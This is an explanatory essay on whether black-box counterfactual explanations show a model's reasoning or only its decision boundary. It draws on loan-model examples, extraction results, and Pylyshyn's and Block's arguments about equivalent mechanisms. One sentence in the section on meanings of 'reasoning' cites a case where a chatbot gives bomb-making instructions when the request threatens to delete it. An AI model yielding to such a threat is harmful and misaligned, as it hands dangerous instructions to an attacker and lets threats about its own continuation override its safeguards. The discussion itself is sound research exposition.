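# Do black-box counterfactual explanations reveal a model's reasoning or only its decision boundary?

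## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what was it meant to show?

A counterfactual explanation states that a decision would have been different if certain input values had been different. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, but would have approved her if she earned £45,000. Telling her this gives her a counterfactual explanation of the refusal. In the 2010s, researchers began using counterfactual explanations to account for the decisions of machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data and whose workings even specialists struggle to follow.

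Anyone who can feed inputs to such a system and read its outputs can find counterfactual explanations without looking inside. That is most of their appeal, and also why people disagree about what they establish. The refused applicant may well take the explanation as an account of how the software reached its answer, though it may tell her only where the answer changes.

### Models, boundaries and access

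Here, a model is a function that takes a list of features, the recorded facts about a case, and returns an output. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes it as f: X → Y, where X contains every possible input and Y every possible output. In machine learning, a training procedure searches a large family of candidate functions for one whose outputs fit past cases with known outcomes. Many models compute a score and compare it with a threshold to get a yes or a no.

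In a simplified example, a bank's model uses two features, yearly income and savings, both in thousands of pounds. It approves a loan when 2 × income + savings is at least 100, and otherwise refuses. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 20 scores 2 × 30 + 20 = 80, so the model refuses her. She sees only the refusal. An auditor checking the bank's lending can submit as many invented applications as he likes, but he too sees only "approved" or "refused". Neither of them knows the formula, or even that there is a score.

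The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a model's decision switches from one outcome to another. On a chart of income against savings, the toy model's boundary is the straight line where 2 × income + savings equals 100. The model refuses applicants below the line and approves those on or above it. A model with hundreds of features also has a boundary, but it is a surface in too many dimensions to draw, and it may curve considerably.

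The auditor has black-box access, which means he can only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access means being able to read and change the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activations (the values it computes along the way). Access to gradients (how fast the output changes as each input changes) falls between the two. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020), a review of 39 papers on methods for finding counterfactuals, lists methods that need the complete internals, methods that need only gradients, and methods that need only outputs.

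The auditor can find a counterfactual explanation using only the model's decisions. He copies the refused application, keeps savings at 20 and tries other incomes. The model approves at 45, refuses at 35, approves at 40, and refuses at 39 and 39.5. He now knows that for someone with these savings the decision switches between 39.5 and 40, and he can truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of 40. If he had varied the savings instead, he could have told her, just as truthfully, that she would have got it at her actual income with savings of 40.

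### The 2017 proposal

The term and its usual definition come from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), whose *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* opens with the example of the £30,000 loan. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a model returned a score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Many such statements are true of any one decision. Wachter and colleagues say the ideal one changes the values as little as possible.

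The phrase "as little as possible" draws on the philosophy of David Lewis. In his 1973 book on counterfactuals, he held that "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the possible world most like ours in which A holds. Wachter and colleagues borrow the idea of the closest possible world, but they draw on the theory of knowledge to argue that such statements explain anything. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues loosen this condition so that it can link two different facts. If a person would not believe p if q were false, then q explains her belief in p, even if q is poor evidence for p. Their example is someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. Star signs don't make people trustworthy, but the star sign still explains the trust. Applied to a model and its score instead of a person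 and her belief, such a statement describes what the model's output depends on, and it can be true even if the model is wrong about the world.

To find the smallest change, they set up an optimisation problem. Let x be the original input, x′ the altered one, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance. The search looks for the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

while it raises the number λ step by step. The squared term penalises missing the desired output; the distance term penalises straying from the original. As λ grows, missing the target costs more and more, until the search settles on an input that very nearly reaches it and has moved no further than it must.

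In the toy model, savings stay at 20, only income can vary, distance is the plain change in income, and the target score is 100. When λ is 0.1, the best income is 38.75, which scores 97.5. The best income rises to 39.875 when λ is 1 and 39.9875 when λ is 10. It approaches 40 from below, and the small shortfall is why the 2017 procedure stops at a solution that is "sufficiently close". If savings can vary too, the result depends on how d weights a pound of income against a pound of savings.

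A search like this uses the score, which the auditor cannot see. Wachter and colleagues ran it with ADAM, a standard training algorithm that follows gradients, so Verma and colleagues classify the method as one that needs gradients. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes the same method as one that requires no access to a model's internals. That description fits the definition, which involves only inputs and outputs, but the 2017 search also needed the slope of the score, which a bank can compute for its own model. Later methods need only queries. For instance, they sample inputs in growing spheres around the original until one gets a different answer.

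The 2017 paper demonstrated the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and law school entrance exam score. It calculated what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. One student, whose prediction was a little above average, would have received an average prediction with an exam score of 34 instead of 39. A black student with a score of 28 would have needed a score of 33.5 and to be white, so the network's prediction for that student depended on race. The paper warns that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual captures only some of the dependencies. Similarly, in the toy model, an applicant who is told that an income of 40 would have sufficed learns nothing about savings, which also affect the decision.

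### An earlier version

Three years earlier, Martens and Provost had proposed something similar for text in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*. Their example was software that classifies web pages to keep firms' advertisements off objectionable ones. Publishers, managers and engineers want to know why it has blocked a particular page. The paper defines an explanation as a set of words in the document such that removing all of them changes the document's class, but removing only some of them does not. For one page that a model had classed as adult content, the set contained six words, including "welcome". That looked like an error until Martens and Provost realized that adult sites often open with a notice welcoming visitors and asking them to confirm their age.

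Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this as the closest work to theirs in machine learning, but say it is tied to documents because it can only delete words and has no obvious way to handle a quantity such as income. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, reply that this misreads a general framework. They extend it by replacing a feature's value with a stand-in, such as the population average, instead of deleting a word. Suppose the bank's average applicant has an income of 45 and savings of 15. Giving the refused applicant the average income raises her score to 110, and the model approves her. Giving her the average savings lowers it to 75. The explanation is then that the bank refused her because her income is below average. Unlike the 2017 search, this doesn't tell her how much more income she needs, but it shows more directly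 which feature counted against her.

### Why leave the box shut

The first reason Wachter and colleagues give for not trying to explain a model's internal logic is its complexity. The leading image classifiers of the time had more than ten million adjustable numbers and chained together over a thousand functions, while a person can hold about seven items in working memory. Even their small law-school network had 941 weights. They thought there might be no comprehensible account of such a system's logic, let alone one that a loan applicant could use.

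Companies also have an interest in secrecy. A bank that publishes its scoring formula gives away a trade secret, may expose personal data from the training records, and lets applicants game the system. A few counterfactuals reveal much less, though the authors add that someone must limit how many the bank has to supply.

The person affected by a decision is usually not an engineer, and she wants to know whether to reapply after a pay rise. The popular alternative at the time was to explain a decision by fitting a simple model around it. Wachter and colleagues use a function of one variable to show that the score can rise or fall in such a model, depending on how wide a range of inputs it is fitted to. A counterfactual involves no approximation. It consists of one input and the model's output for it, which anyone with access to the model can check. This made counterfactuals attractive as a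 response to European data protection law, when people were arguing over whether that law gave a right to an explanation.

### What the authors claimed

The 2017 paper notes that most writing on the subject uses "explanation" for an attempt to convey the "internal state or logic" of an algorithm, whereas counterfactuals describe "a dependency on the external facts" that led to the decision. Its conclusion adds that counterfactuals do not try to clarify how a system makes its decisions internally, and may be insufficient where it matters to understand how the system functions or the rationale for a decision. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) still presents them as offering alternatives to the user without trying to explain the model's inner logic.

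Yet the first of the paper's three aims for explanations is to help the person understand why the system reached a particular decision. The others are to give her grounds to contest it and to show her what to change. The paper argues that none of these aims depends on explaining the system's internal logic. Its best example concerns contesting a decision. An applicant who learns that she was rejected because of low income can object that the bank has her income wrong. She does not need to know how the system came to treat income as relevant, though the paper grants that she might like to.

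Later writers disagree about whether a counterfactual explains why a decision was made. Verma and colleagues hold that counterfactuals "do not explicitly answer the 'why' part of a decision", and complain that they fail to identify the principal reason for it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues take "why did the system decide this?" to mean "which data inputs caused it to decide this?", and on that reading a counterfactual answers the question directly.

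### Three things "reasoning" can mean

Much of this disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. People who ask for a model's reasoning may want any of three things, and a counterfactual provides some of them better than others.

They may want to know which inputs made a difference to this decision. Income did for the toy applicant, because raising it to 40 and leaving everything else unchanged turns the refusal into an approval. One successful test is enough to show that, but it doesn't show whether income was the principal reason, since extra savings would also have changed the outcome. Verma and colleagues miss this distinction.

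They may want the general rule that relates inputs to outputs for all applicants. In the toy case, that rule is 2 × income + savings ≥ 100, and someone who knew it could predict every decision the bank's model makes. Martens and Provost distinguish how a model works on a particular instance from how it works in general, and they try to explain only the former.

Someone asking for an explanation may instead want the mechanism, the internal steps and parts by which the model turns an input into an output. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019), by the same three authors as the original proposal, distinguishes work on how a model functions internally from work on how it behaved and why, and puts counterfactuals in the second group. The difference matters most to someone who has to repair a system. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research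 on the internals of neural networks, describes a tester who finds that a chatbot will give bomb-making instructions if the request includes a threat to delete the chatbot. The tester has learned that the threat makes a difference, but not which components failed or what to change in them.

In the toy model, the mechanism is whatever the bank's computer does between receiving "30, 20" and returning "refused". The formula suggests that it doubles the income, adds the savings and compares the total with 100, but the applicant and the auditor cannot see whether it does.

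## What does a counterfactual reveal about the decision boundary?

The applicant the toy bank refused has an income of 30 and savings of 20, and the model approves anyone whose 2 × income + savings is at least 100. Suppose the bank wants to give her the nearest counterfactual, the approved application closest to her own. The bank must first decide how to measure closeness, so the counterfactual she receives will depend on that choice as well as on the model.

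### One model, three nearest counterfactuals

The obvious choice is straight-line distance on the chart of income against savings. The shortest path from a point to a line meets the line at a right angle. For this applicant, that path adds 8 to income and 4 to savings and ends at (38, 24), where the score is 76 + 24 = 100. Its length is √(8² + 4²), or about 8.9.

The bank could instead measure a step by adding up the changes, which gives the same step a length of 8 + 4 = 12. A unit of income then adds as much length as a unit of savings but twice as much to the score, so the shortest way to reach the line is to raise income by 10 and leave savings alone.

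Or the bank might decide that income is harder to change than savings, and count each unit of change in income three times as heavily. Raising income by 10 then counts as a distance of 30, while raising savings by 20 counts as 20, so the nearest counterfactual keeps her income the same and raises her savings to 40. The model has not changed. An applicant who took these counterfactuals as a guide to what the bank cares about would conclude from one that it weighs income and savings together, from another that it looks only at income, and from the last that it looks only at savings.

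Wachter and colleagues met the same problem in their law-school experiment. They recommend dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely it varies across the data, and then adding up the results. Changing a feature that varies a lot then adds little to the total. If savings vary three times as widely as income among the bank's customers, this formula produces the three-to-one weighting above, so a bank with the same model but different customers could give a different answer.

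The counterfactual can depend heavily on how distance is measured, as the network tested by Wachter and colleagues shows. Under their recommended distance, one student needed an exam score of 34 instead of 39, with an earlier grade average of 3.1 unchanged. Under plain squared distance, the same student needed a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. Grades span a much narrower range than exam scores, so plain distance treats a large drop in grades as a small change. For another student, it produced a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4. Wachter and colleagues offer their own formula only as a sensible first choice, to be refined case by case.

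The toy bank's three answers are all true, and each gives a real point on the boundary. But a reader who doesn't know the distance measure can't tell how much of an answer comes from the model and how much from how the bank defines a small change.

### What one exact answer fixes

If the bank tells the applicant that (38, 24) is the nearest approved application by straight-line distance, and she also knows that the boundary is a straight line, she can work out the whole boundary. The step from her application to the counterfactual is (8, 4), and the boundary runs at right angles to that step through (38, 24). Its equation is therefore 8 × income + 4 × savings = 8 × 38 + 4 × 24 = 400, or 2 × income + savings = 100. The bank refused her application, so she also knows that her side of the line is the refused side.

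*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one exact counterfactual determines the whole decision boundary of a linear model, for any number of features and any differentiable distance measure (roughly, one without sharp corners). The linearity assumption is more realistic than it sounds because, according to the paper, regulators often restrict nonlinear models in fields like banking, and the result also covers logistic regression, a standard method of credit scoring.

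A distance that adds up the changes has corners, and it reveals less. When the applicant learns that the nearest approval by that measure is (40, 20), she knows that the line passes through that point and that income counts for at least as much as savings, but not how much more. She would have received the same answer from a bank that ignored savings and approved everyone with an income of at least 40, or from one that counted savings against applicants and approved them when 2 × income − savings was at least 60.

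A second counterfactual is enough to identify the toy model's boundary. For someone with an income of 30 and savings of 30, the nearest approval is (35, 30), and only one line passes through both this point and the first counterfactual. Otto and colleagues' general procedure for such distances uses one more counterfactual than the model has features, which would be three here.

Most models that people want explained are not linear. For these models, an exact nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance still gives a point on the boundary. It also shows that every input closer to the original gets the same decision as the original. If the nearest approval is 8.9 away, the model refuses everyone closer than that. Where the boundary is smooth, the counterfactual also gives the boundary's direction at that point.

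Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that the line from an input to its closest counterfactual is perpendicular to the decision boundary where the boundary is smooth. A ball centred on the input that just reaches the counterfactual touches the boundary there without crossing it, so the two surfaces share a tangent plane. The ball's radius is perpendicular to that plane, and so to the boundary. For the refused applicant, a unit of income therefore counts for twice as much as a unit of savings near (38, 24), whatever the boundary's shape elsewhere.

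These conclusions hold only if the counterfactual is exactly the nearest one. Practical methods search for it, and a search can stop early or settle in the wrong place. Wachter and colleagues restart theirs from several random points because it may get stuck at an answer that is only the best in its neighbourhood. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) approximates the nearest counterfactual for an auditor who needs to limit queries. It builds a statistical estimate of where the boundary runs and chooses the queries it expects to be most useful. Any such search returns an input that gets a different decision and is probably fairly close to the original. Without a stronger guarantee, the applicant knows only that the decision switches at least once between her application and the other one.

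### A bank with a round boundary

Even an exact counterfactual reveals little about a boundary that may curve. A second bank might approve an application only if it falls inside a disc centred on (46, 28) with a radius of about 8.9, which touches the first bank's line at (38, 24). For the applicant at (30, 20), the nearest approval is again at (38, 24), reached by the same step of (8, 4). The two boundaries also run in the same direction at that point.

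Elsewhere the two banks have little in common. The first approves a man with an income of 60 and savings of 40, whose score is 160. The second refuses him because he is outside its disc, more than 18 from the centre. His nearest counterfactual is roughly (52.8, 33.8), so the second bank could truthfully tell him that he would have got the loan if he had earned less and saved less. The woman at (30, 20) could also be refused for earning too much, since with savings of 24 the second bank approves incomes from 38 to 54 and refuses 55.

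The auditor would find this out by submitting an application at (60, 40). The applicant has only one counterfactual and can't make further queries, so she can't tell which bank she is dealing with.

A model learned from data can have a decision boundary that no person would have drawn, and that boundary can move with little change in the model's accuracy. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) reports experiments that kept a model's internal representation of the data fixed and changed only the classifier on top of it. Predictive performance stayed largely the same, but the boundary shifted relative to the data, and the counterfactuals shifted with it. A counterfactual therefore applies to one particular boundary, and a bank that replaces its model with an equally accurate one may have to withdraw advice based on the old model's counterfactuals.

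### How much can one counterfactual rule out?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this worry into a mathematical test. They start with the set of all functions that the model might be, given what the recipient of the explanation already knows. They remove every function that would have given her a different output, and then every function for which the explanation would be false. If she learns anything substantial about the model from the explanation, the second removal should shrink the set in a way that matters.

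Counting the functions would not measure that, since an explanation can eliminate infinitely many of them and still leave every question open. They use Rademacher complexity, a standard quantity in learning theory. Pick n applicants at random and toss a coin for each to decide whether to label them "approve" or "refuse". Find the function in the set that fits these random labels best, and average its fit over many rounds. In symbols, with σᵢ equal to +1 or −1 by coin toss, it is the expected value of

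max over f of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)

(strictly, the least upper bound where there is no maximum). A set that can fit any pattern of labels gets the highest possible score, and someone who knows only that the model is in that set can't predict anything about its decisions on other applicants. An explanation is informative if it lowers this score.

Suppose an applicant knows only that the bank's score varies continuously, and is told that the model would have approved her at (45, 25). This tells her nothing about how the model treats anyone at any other point. However many other applicants are chosen at random, and whatever decisions they are given, some continuous function produces exactly those decisions, refuses her as she is, and approves at (45, 25) through a bump narrow enough to miss everybody else. So the counterfactual has not lowered the complexity of the set of functions that fit what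 she knows. The same argument works for differentiable functions and for decision trees of unlimited depth, which reach a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions.

In their abstract, Günther and colleagues say without qualification that counterfactual explanations are uninformative for differentiable functions, but the proposition behind this covers weak counterfactuals, meaning any input that gets a different decision. They prove that strong counterfactuals, meaning the exact nearest such input, are informative even for the set of all differentiable functions, because every closer input must get the same decision as the original. If the model refuses everyone within 8.9 of the applicant, no function consistent with the explanation can approve a random person inside that zone, so the complexity drops. Günther and colleagues add that practical methods never guarantee a strong counterfactual,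 so the negative result is the one that applies in practice.

Weak counterfactuals do pass the test when the set of possible models is small enough. One example is the set of trees with a limited number of questions. A shallow tree can divide people into only so many groups, and accommodating the counterfactual uses up one of them. Another is the set of Lipschitz functions, whose output can change only so fast as the input changes. For these, the proposition requires the bank to reveal the score at the counterfactual as well as the decision. Suppose the bank says that (45, 25) scores 115 against a threshold of 100, and that the score never changes by more than 3 per unit of distance. Then the score cannot fall below 100 within a distance of 15 ÷ 3 = 5, so everyone in that circle gets a loan. The counterfactual (38, 24) makes the smallest possible change, which Wachter and colleagues regard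 as ideal. Its score is exactly 100, so the same calculation gives a radius of zero and guarantees a loan only at that point.

The test is strict because the set of possible models depends on what the recipient knows, even when the actual model is simple. The toy bank's rule is very simple, but by this standard someone who can't assume that learns nothing from a counterfactual. The test is also lenient, since any reduction in complexity counts, even if the cleared zone is only a pound wide. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can so far determine only whether an explanation carries information, not how much.

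They also consider the objection that a local explanation is meant to explain one decision, not the whole function. They reply that every practical method of finding explanations probes the model at other inputs, so its output must rule out some ways the model could behave there. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the applicant needs this information. A better reason to want it is that she won't reapply with exactly (45, 25), since by then her income might be 46.3 and she might be a year older.

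### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines this gap between the point in the explanation and the life of the person who receives it. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, and suggests that she raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year, save it, and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold after her age and income change, but the counterfactual guarantees neither. She may also assume that the same advice would work for people like her, which the counterfactual doesn't guarantee either.

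Günther and colleagues propose that the bank check these assumptions and print the results next to the counterfactual, on an "explanation card". The main item on the card is a region of stability, a box that contains the counterfactual and in which the model approves everyone. A box is a range for each feature, possibly with no upper limit. The card can also describe a box around the original application in which the model refuses everyone and the same change would get each of them approved. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with either kind of box is informative in the sense of the 2025 paper, even when the model could be any continuous function, and that one with neither is not. Knowing that more savings never hurt is not enough by itself, because it guarantees approval only along a line leading away from the counterfactual, and a random applicant has no chance of falling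 exactly on that line.

A card stating the range of incomes and savings over which the advice holds would distinguish the two toy banks. Both approve (45, 25). The bank with the straight boundary could promise approval for any income above 40 with any savings above 20. The bank with the disc could at best promise it for incomes between roughly 40 and 52 and savings between roughly 22 and 34, and the upper limits would alert the applicant that a higher income or more savings might lead to rejection. Neither bank could offer a box around (38, 24), because that point is on the decision boundary.

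The paper's loan card comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data. The bank advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account and put in 100 marks. The advice holds as long as the savings stay above that sum and the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a change of job might. In another example, a model that predicts income would give a favourable result to someone with a master's degree who works 32 hours a week. That result is no longer guaranteed if the person's education goes beyond a master's, a limit few people would have guessed from the counterfactual alone.

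Decision trees make the boxes easy to compute. Each question on the way to a decision sets a limit on one feature, and the limits together form the box. Both of the paper's counterfactual cards rely on this method, which doesn't carry over directly to a neural network. The boxes may also be tiny, though the card would show this. The bank has to produce the card because it can inspect the model. An auditor who submits a thousand applications from inside a box and sees them all approved has good evidence against a large pocket of refusals, but can't rule out a small one.

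### Rebuilding the boundary from many counterfactuals

An auditor who collects many exact nearest counterfactuals can reconstruct much more of the boundary. Each one supplies a flat surface that touches the boundary at a known point. If the set of approved applications is convex, meaning that a straight line between two approved applications never leaves it, these surfaces enclose it. Dissanayake and Dutta calculate that, with n counterfactuals for randomly chosen inputs and d features, the share of inputs on which the reconstruction and the model disagree shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d−1)).

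For two features, the exponent is −2, so doubling the number of counterfactuals cuts the disagreement to a quarter. For 11 features, the exponent is −0.2, and halving the disagreement takes 32 times as many counterfactuals. For 21 features, it takes 1,024 times as many. Where the approved region curves inwards, the disagreement is even harder to reduce, because the nearest counterfactuals cluster on some parts of the boundary and leave other parts with none.

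For networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, the boundary consists of flat pieces. Dissanayake and Dutta divide the space of inputs into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each, so one nearest counterfactual per cell is enough to recover it. If the boundary crosses k cells, and v is the smallest share of inputs whose nearest counterfactual lands in any one of them, the chance that n counterfactuals recover the whole boundary is at least 1 − k(1 − v)ⁿ. With 100 cells that each attract one input in a hundred, about 760 counterfactuals give at least a 95 per cent chance. If one cell attracts only one input in a thousand, the formula gives about 7,600. A more crumpled boundary crosses more cells, and more of them attract few inputs, so recovering it takes more counterfactuals.

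Their experiments went better than the theory might suggest. They trained small neural networks on four public datasets covering incomes, reoffending, credit card defaults and home-equity loans, and generated counterfactuals with the 2017 method, which does not guarantee finding the nearest counterfactual. After 400 queries, a second network fitted to the answers agreed with the original on 94 to 99 per cent of real cases it had not seen, and on 91 to 96 per cent of inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space.

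This result and the claim by Günther and colleagues that uninformative explanations remain uninformative however many are collected rest on different assumptions. Their claim holds when, as far as the observer knows, the model could be any differentiable function. Fitting a second network assumes that the boundary is one a small trained network would have, and that assumption worked on these datasets. Dissanayake and Dutta also found that models whose output changes more slowly were easier to reconstruct, which fits the result for Lipschitz functions. They recovered the pattern of decisions, and recovering the weights that produce it is a separate task.

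## Can two models share a decision boundary and compute it differently?

Suppose the auditor has recovered the toy bank's whole decision boundary. He can predict every decision, but he still doesn't know what steps the bank's computer takes to reach each one, because different programs can make the same decisions.

### Three programs for one rule

A weighted-sum program doubles the income, adds the savings and compares the total with 100. For the applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 20, it computes 80 and refuses her.

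A subtraction program subtracts twice the income from 100 and checks whether the savings are at least that amount. For the same applicant, it computes 100 − 60 = 40 and refuses her because her savings of 20 are less than 40.

A lookup program stores the answer to every possible application and reads off the one it needs, without doing any arithmetic. If the bank's form accepts whole pounds up to £200,000 for both income and savings, the table has 200,001 × 200,001 entries, or about 40 billion. Each yes-or-no entry takes one bit, so the table is about five gigabytes and would fit on a phone.

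The programs give the same answer to every application the form accepts, so they are functionally equivalent and share a boundary, but they compute different things to reach that answer. The subtraction program computes 40, which is also the savings figure in one of the applicant's counterfactuals. If the bank tells her that she would have got the loan with savings of 40, she may think the computer compared her 20 with a required 40. That explanation fits only the subtraction program, though the counterfactual is true of all three.

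### Why no query can tell them apart

The argument that black-box counterfactuals cannot distinguish such programs is short:

1. A black-box counterfactual method receives nothing from a model except its outputs for the inputs submitted.
2. Functionally equivalent models give the same output for every input.
3. The method's opening query therefore gets the same output from both models. The method chooses each further query on the basis of the outputs so far, so it goes on to submit the same queries to both and to receive the same answers.
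4. It ends with identical records for the two models, and so it returns the same explanation for both.
5. If the models reach their outputs by different steps, the explanation cannot show which steps took place.

Methods that make random choices during the search also return the same explanation for both models if the random choices are the same. More queries or a better search can't distinguish the models, because even the exact nearest counterfactual depends only on the distance measure and the output for each input. The gradient-based search of Wachter and colleagues also can't distinguish two models that give the same score for every input, because the gradient at a point depends only on the scores around it.

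The argument assumes exact equivalence. If two programs give different outputs for even one application, the auditor can distinguish them by submitting it, though he might have to find it among 40 billion. The argument also assumes that he learns nothing about the model except its outputs. If he knew that the bank's program took up only a few kilobytes, for example, he could rule out the lookup table.

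Counterfactuals can still show what a decision depends on. All three programs' decisions depend on income and savings in the same way, and the auditor's queries correctly reveal that dependence.

### Which check refused her?

The three loan programs differ in their arithmetic, and an applicant might reasonably not care. She has more reason to care how the decision is computed at a bank that refuses anyone whose postcode is on a certain list and anyone whose income is below 40. A postcode-first program checks the postcode and looks at the income only if the postcode is not on the list. An income-first program makes the same checks in the opposite order and refuses exactly the same people.

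Both programs refuse an applicant with a listed postcode and an income of 30, but the postcode-first program does so without reading her income, and the income-first program without reading her postcode. Her counterfactuals are the same under both. To get the loan, she needs an unlisted postcode and an income of at least 40, and changing only one of these would still leave her refused. Which check turned her down depends on which program the bank runs, and her counterfactuals can't show which.

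A tester who changes one feature at a time sees that neither change affects the refusal and may wrongly conclude that neither feature matters. Changing both together corrects that mistake but doesn't reveal the order of the checks. By submitting a listed postcode with an income of 60, he can show that the bank refuses people because of where they live, but he can't show that it refused her for that reason.

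The bank might also run a program that always makes both checks and refuses if either fails. In that case she failed both checks, and neither failure caused the refusal more than the other.

Response time could settle the matter if each check takes long enough to measure. The number of checks each program makes depends on the application:

| Application | Postcode-first | Income-first | Always both |
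|---|---|---|---|
| Listed postcode, income 30 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Listed postcode, income 60 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unlisted postcode, income 30 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Unlisted postcode, income 60 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The applicant's own case takes one check under either ordering, so timing her application would not reveal the order. The auditor would have to time other people's applications, work out the order from those, and assume that the program used the same order for hers. The bank could hide the order by making the program take the same total time to return every answer.

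### Weak and strong equivalence

Psychologists have the same difficulty with people, because they can record people's answers but can't observe their thinking. By the early 1970s, researchers who simulated human thought on computers distinguished weak from strong equivalence between a model and a person, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn later developed the distinction. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, calls two theories "weakly equivalent" when they specify different mechanisms that produce the same input-output behaviour. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, summarise Pylyshyn's notion of strong equivalence: two strongly equivalent systems compute the same function by the same step-by-step procedure, built from the same basic operations. By these definitions, the loan programs are weakly but not strongly equivalent.

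For example, Pylyshyn points out in *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998) that a computer adds and multiplies with binary numbers and operations that suit its circuits. This is very different from the method children learn at school, so a psychologist who wants to know how people do sums learns little from building a machine that gets the same answers.

Besides answers, psychologists look for evidence of the steps that produce them. *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of Pylyshyn's 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*, describes several kinds. People can think aloud while they solve a problem, though they may miss steps or make up reasons afterwards. Cameras can record where they look. Researchers can also measure how long people take, assuming that more steps need more time. The same reasoning applies to a pocket calculator. If it takes longer to find the logarithms of large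 numbers than those of small ones, but adds large and small numbers equally fast, the difference is a clue to its method. If it is unusually quick with the logarithm of 1, it may have stored that answer, as the lookup program would.

Timing evidence can mislead. In one well-known experiment, people memorised a map, pictured it, and pressed a button when they could "see" a named place. They took longer when the place was further from the one they had just attended to, and most researchers concluded that mental images have something like spatial extent. When Pylyshyn and his colleagues instead asked people to imagine a light going off in one place and coming on in another, the effect of distance disappeared. Pylyshyn suspects that the original delays came from people's beliefs about travelling across a map, not from the way the mind stores images. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*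 goes further, arguing that the kinds of evidence available to psychologists cannot decide between rival models of a mental computation unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state. The auditor has a milder form of this problem, because he can infer from a measured delay how many checks a program made only if he knows how long the bank's computer takes over each.

Answers alone sometimes support stronger conclusions than this suggests. The 1984 chapter also describes researchers who used only children's subtraction mistakes to work out detailed models of how the children subtract. The mistakes looked random until someone explained them by a set of small faulty rules. The inference is good because a simple set of faulty rules is a likelier source of those mistakes than a complicated one. But that judgement of plausibility goes beyond the answers, since a child who had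 memorised every wrong answer would have written the same ones.

### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a lookup table to argue against the view that a system is intelligent if it is capable of behaving intelligently, whatever goes on inside it. His target included the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

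Block imagines a list of every sequence of sentences that a person could type in an hour, which is finite because there are finitely many words. A large team of programmers keeps the sequences that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and stores them in a machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on for the hour. The machine answers sensibly whatever the judge types, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and all the wit in its replies comes from the programmers.

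Block says explicitly that his two systems are alike both in what they do and in what they would have done if the inputs had been different. In one version, the programmers base every reply on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. If a tester had mentioned the weather instead of the news, the machine would have given Aunt Bertha's answer, so every counterfactual explanation of her replies would also be true of the machine's.

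One objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about what goes on inside. He replies with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are superb, but nobody who learns his method thinks he is good at chess. So, Block says, people already accept that good performance can mislead them about intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, shows that it is unintelligent. Whichever side is right about what intelligence requires, the machine finds its replies by searching a list, unlike Aunt Bertha.

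Nobody could build Block's lookup-table machine. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of a hundred words, and although most are nonsense, the sensible ones would still far exceed any possible memory. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. A real chatbot's physical size rules out such a table, but that size is again side information, which a tester could not learn from the chatbot's replies.

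### Networks that change inside and not outside

The loan programs and Block's machine are hypothetical, but anyone with a trained neural network can make copies that give the same outputs and work differently inside. The simplest case is a two-layer linear network, which multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁ to get the hidden layer's values, then multiplies those by a second matrix W₂ to get the output, W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q other than the identity, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden layer's values but not the output, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel.

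The toy bank's score fits this form. In a "copying" network, the hidden layer holds income and savings unchanged, (30, 20) for the refused applicant, and the output layer computes 2 × 30 + 1 × 20 = 80. In a "summing" network, one hidden unit holds income plus savings and the other holds savings alone, (50, 20) for the same applicant, and the output layer computes 2 × 50 − 1 × 20 = 80. The two networks agree on every applicant because 2 × (income + savings) − savings equals 2 × income + savings. Someone who looked only at the summing network's output layer would see a minus sign and might think savings counted against the applicant.

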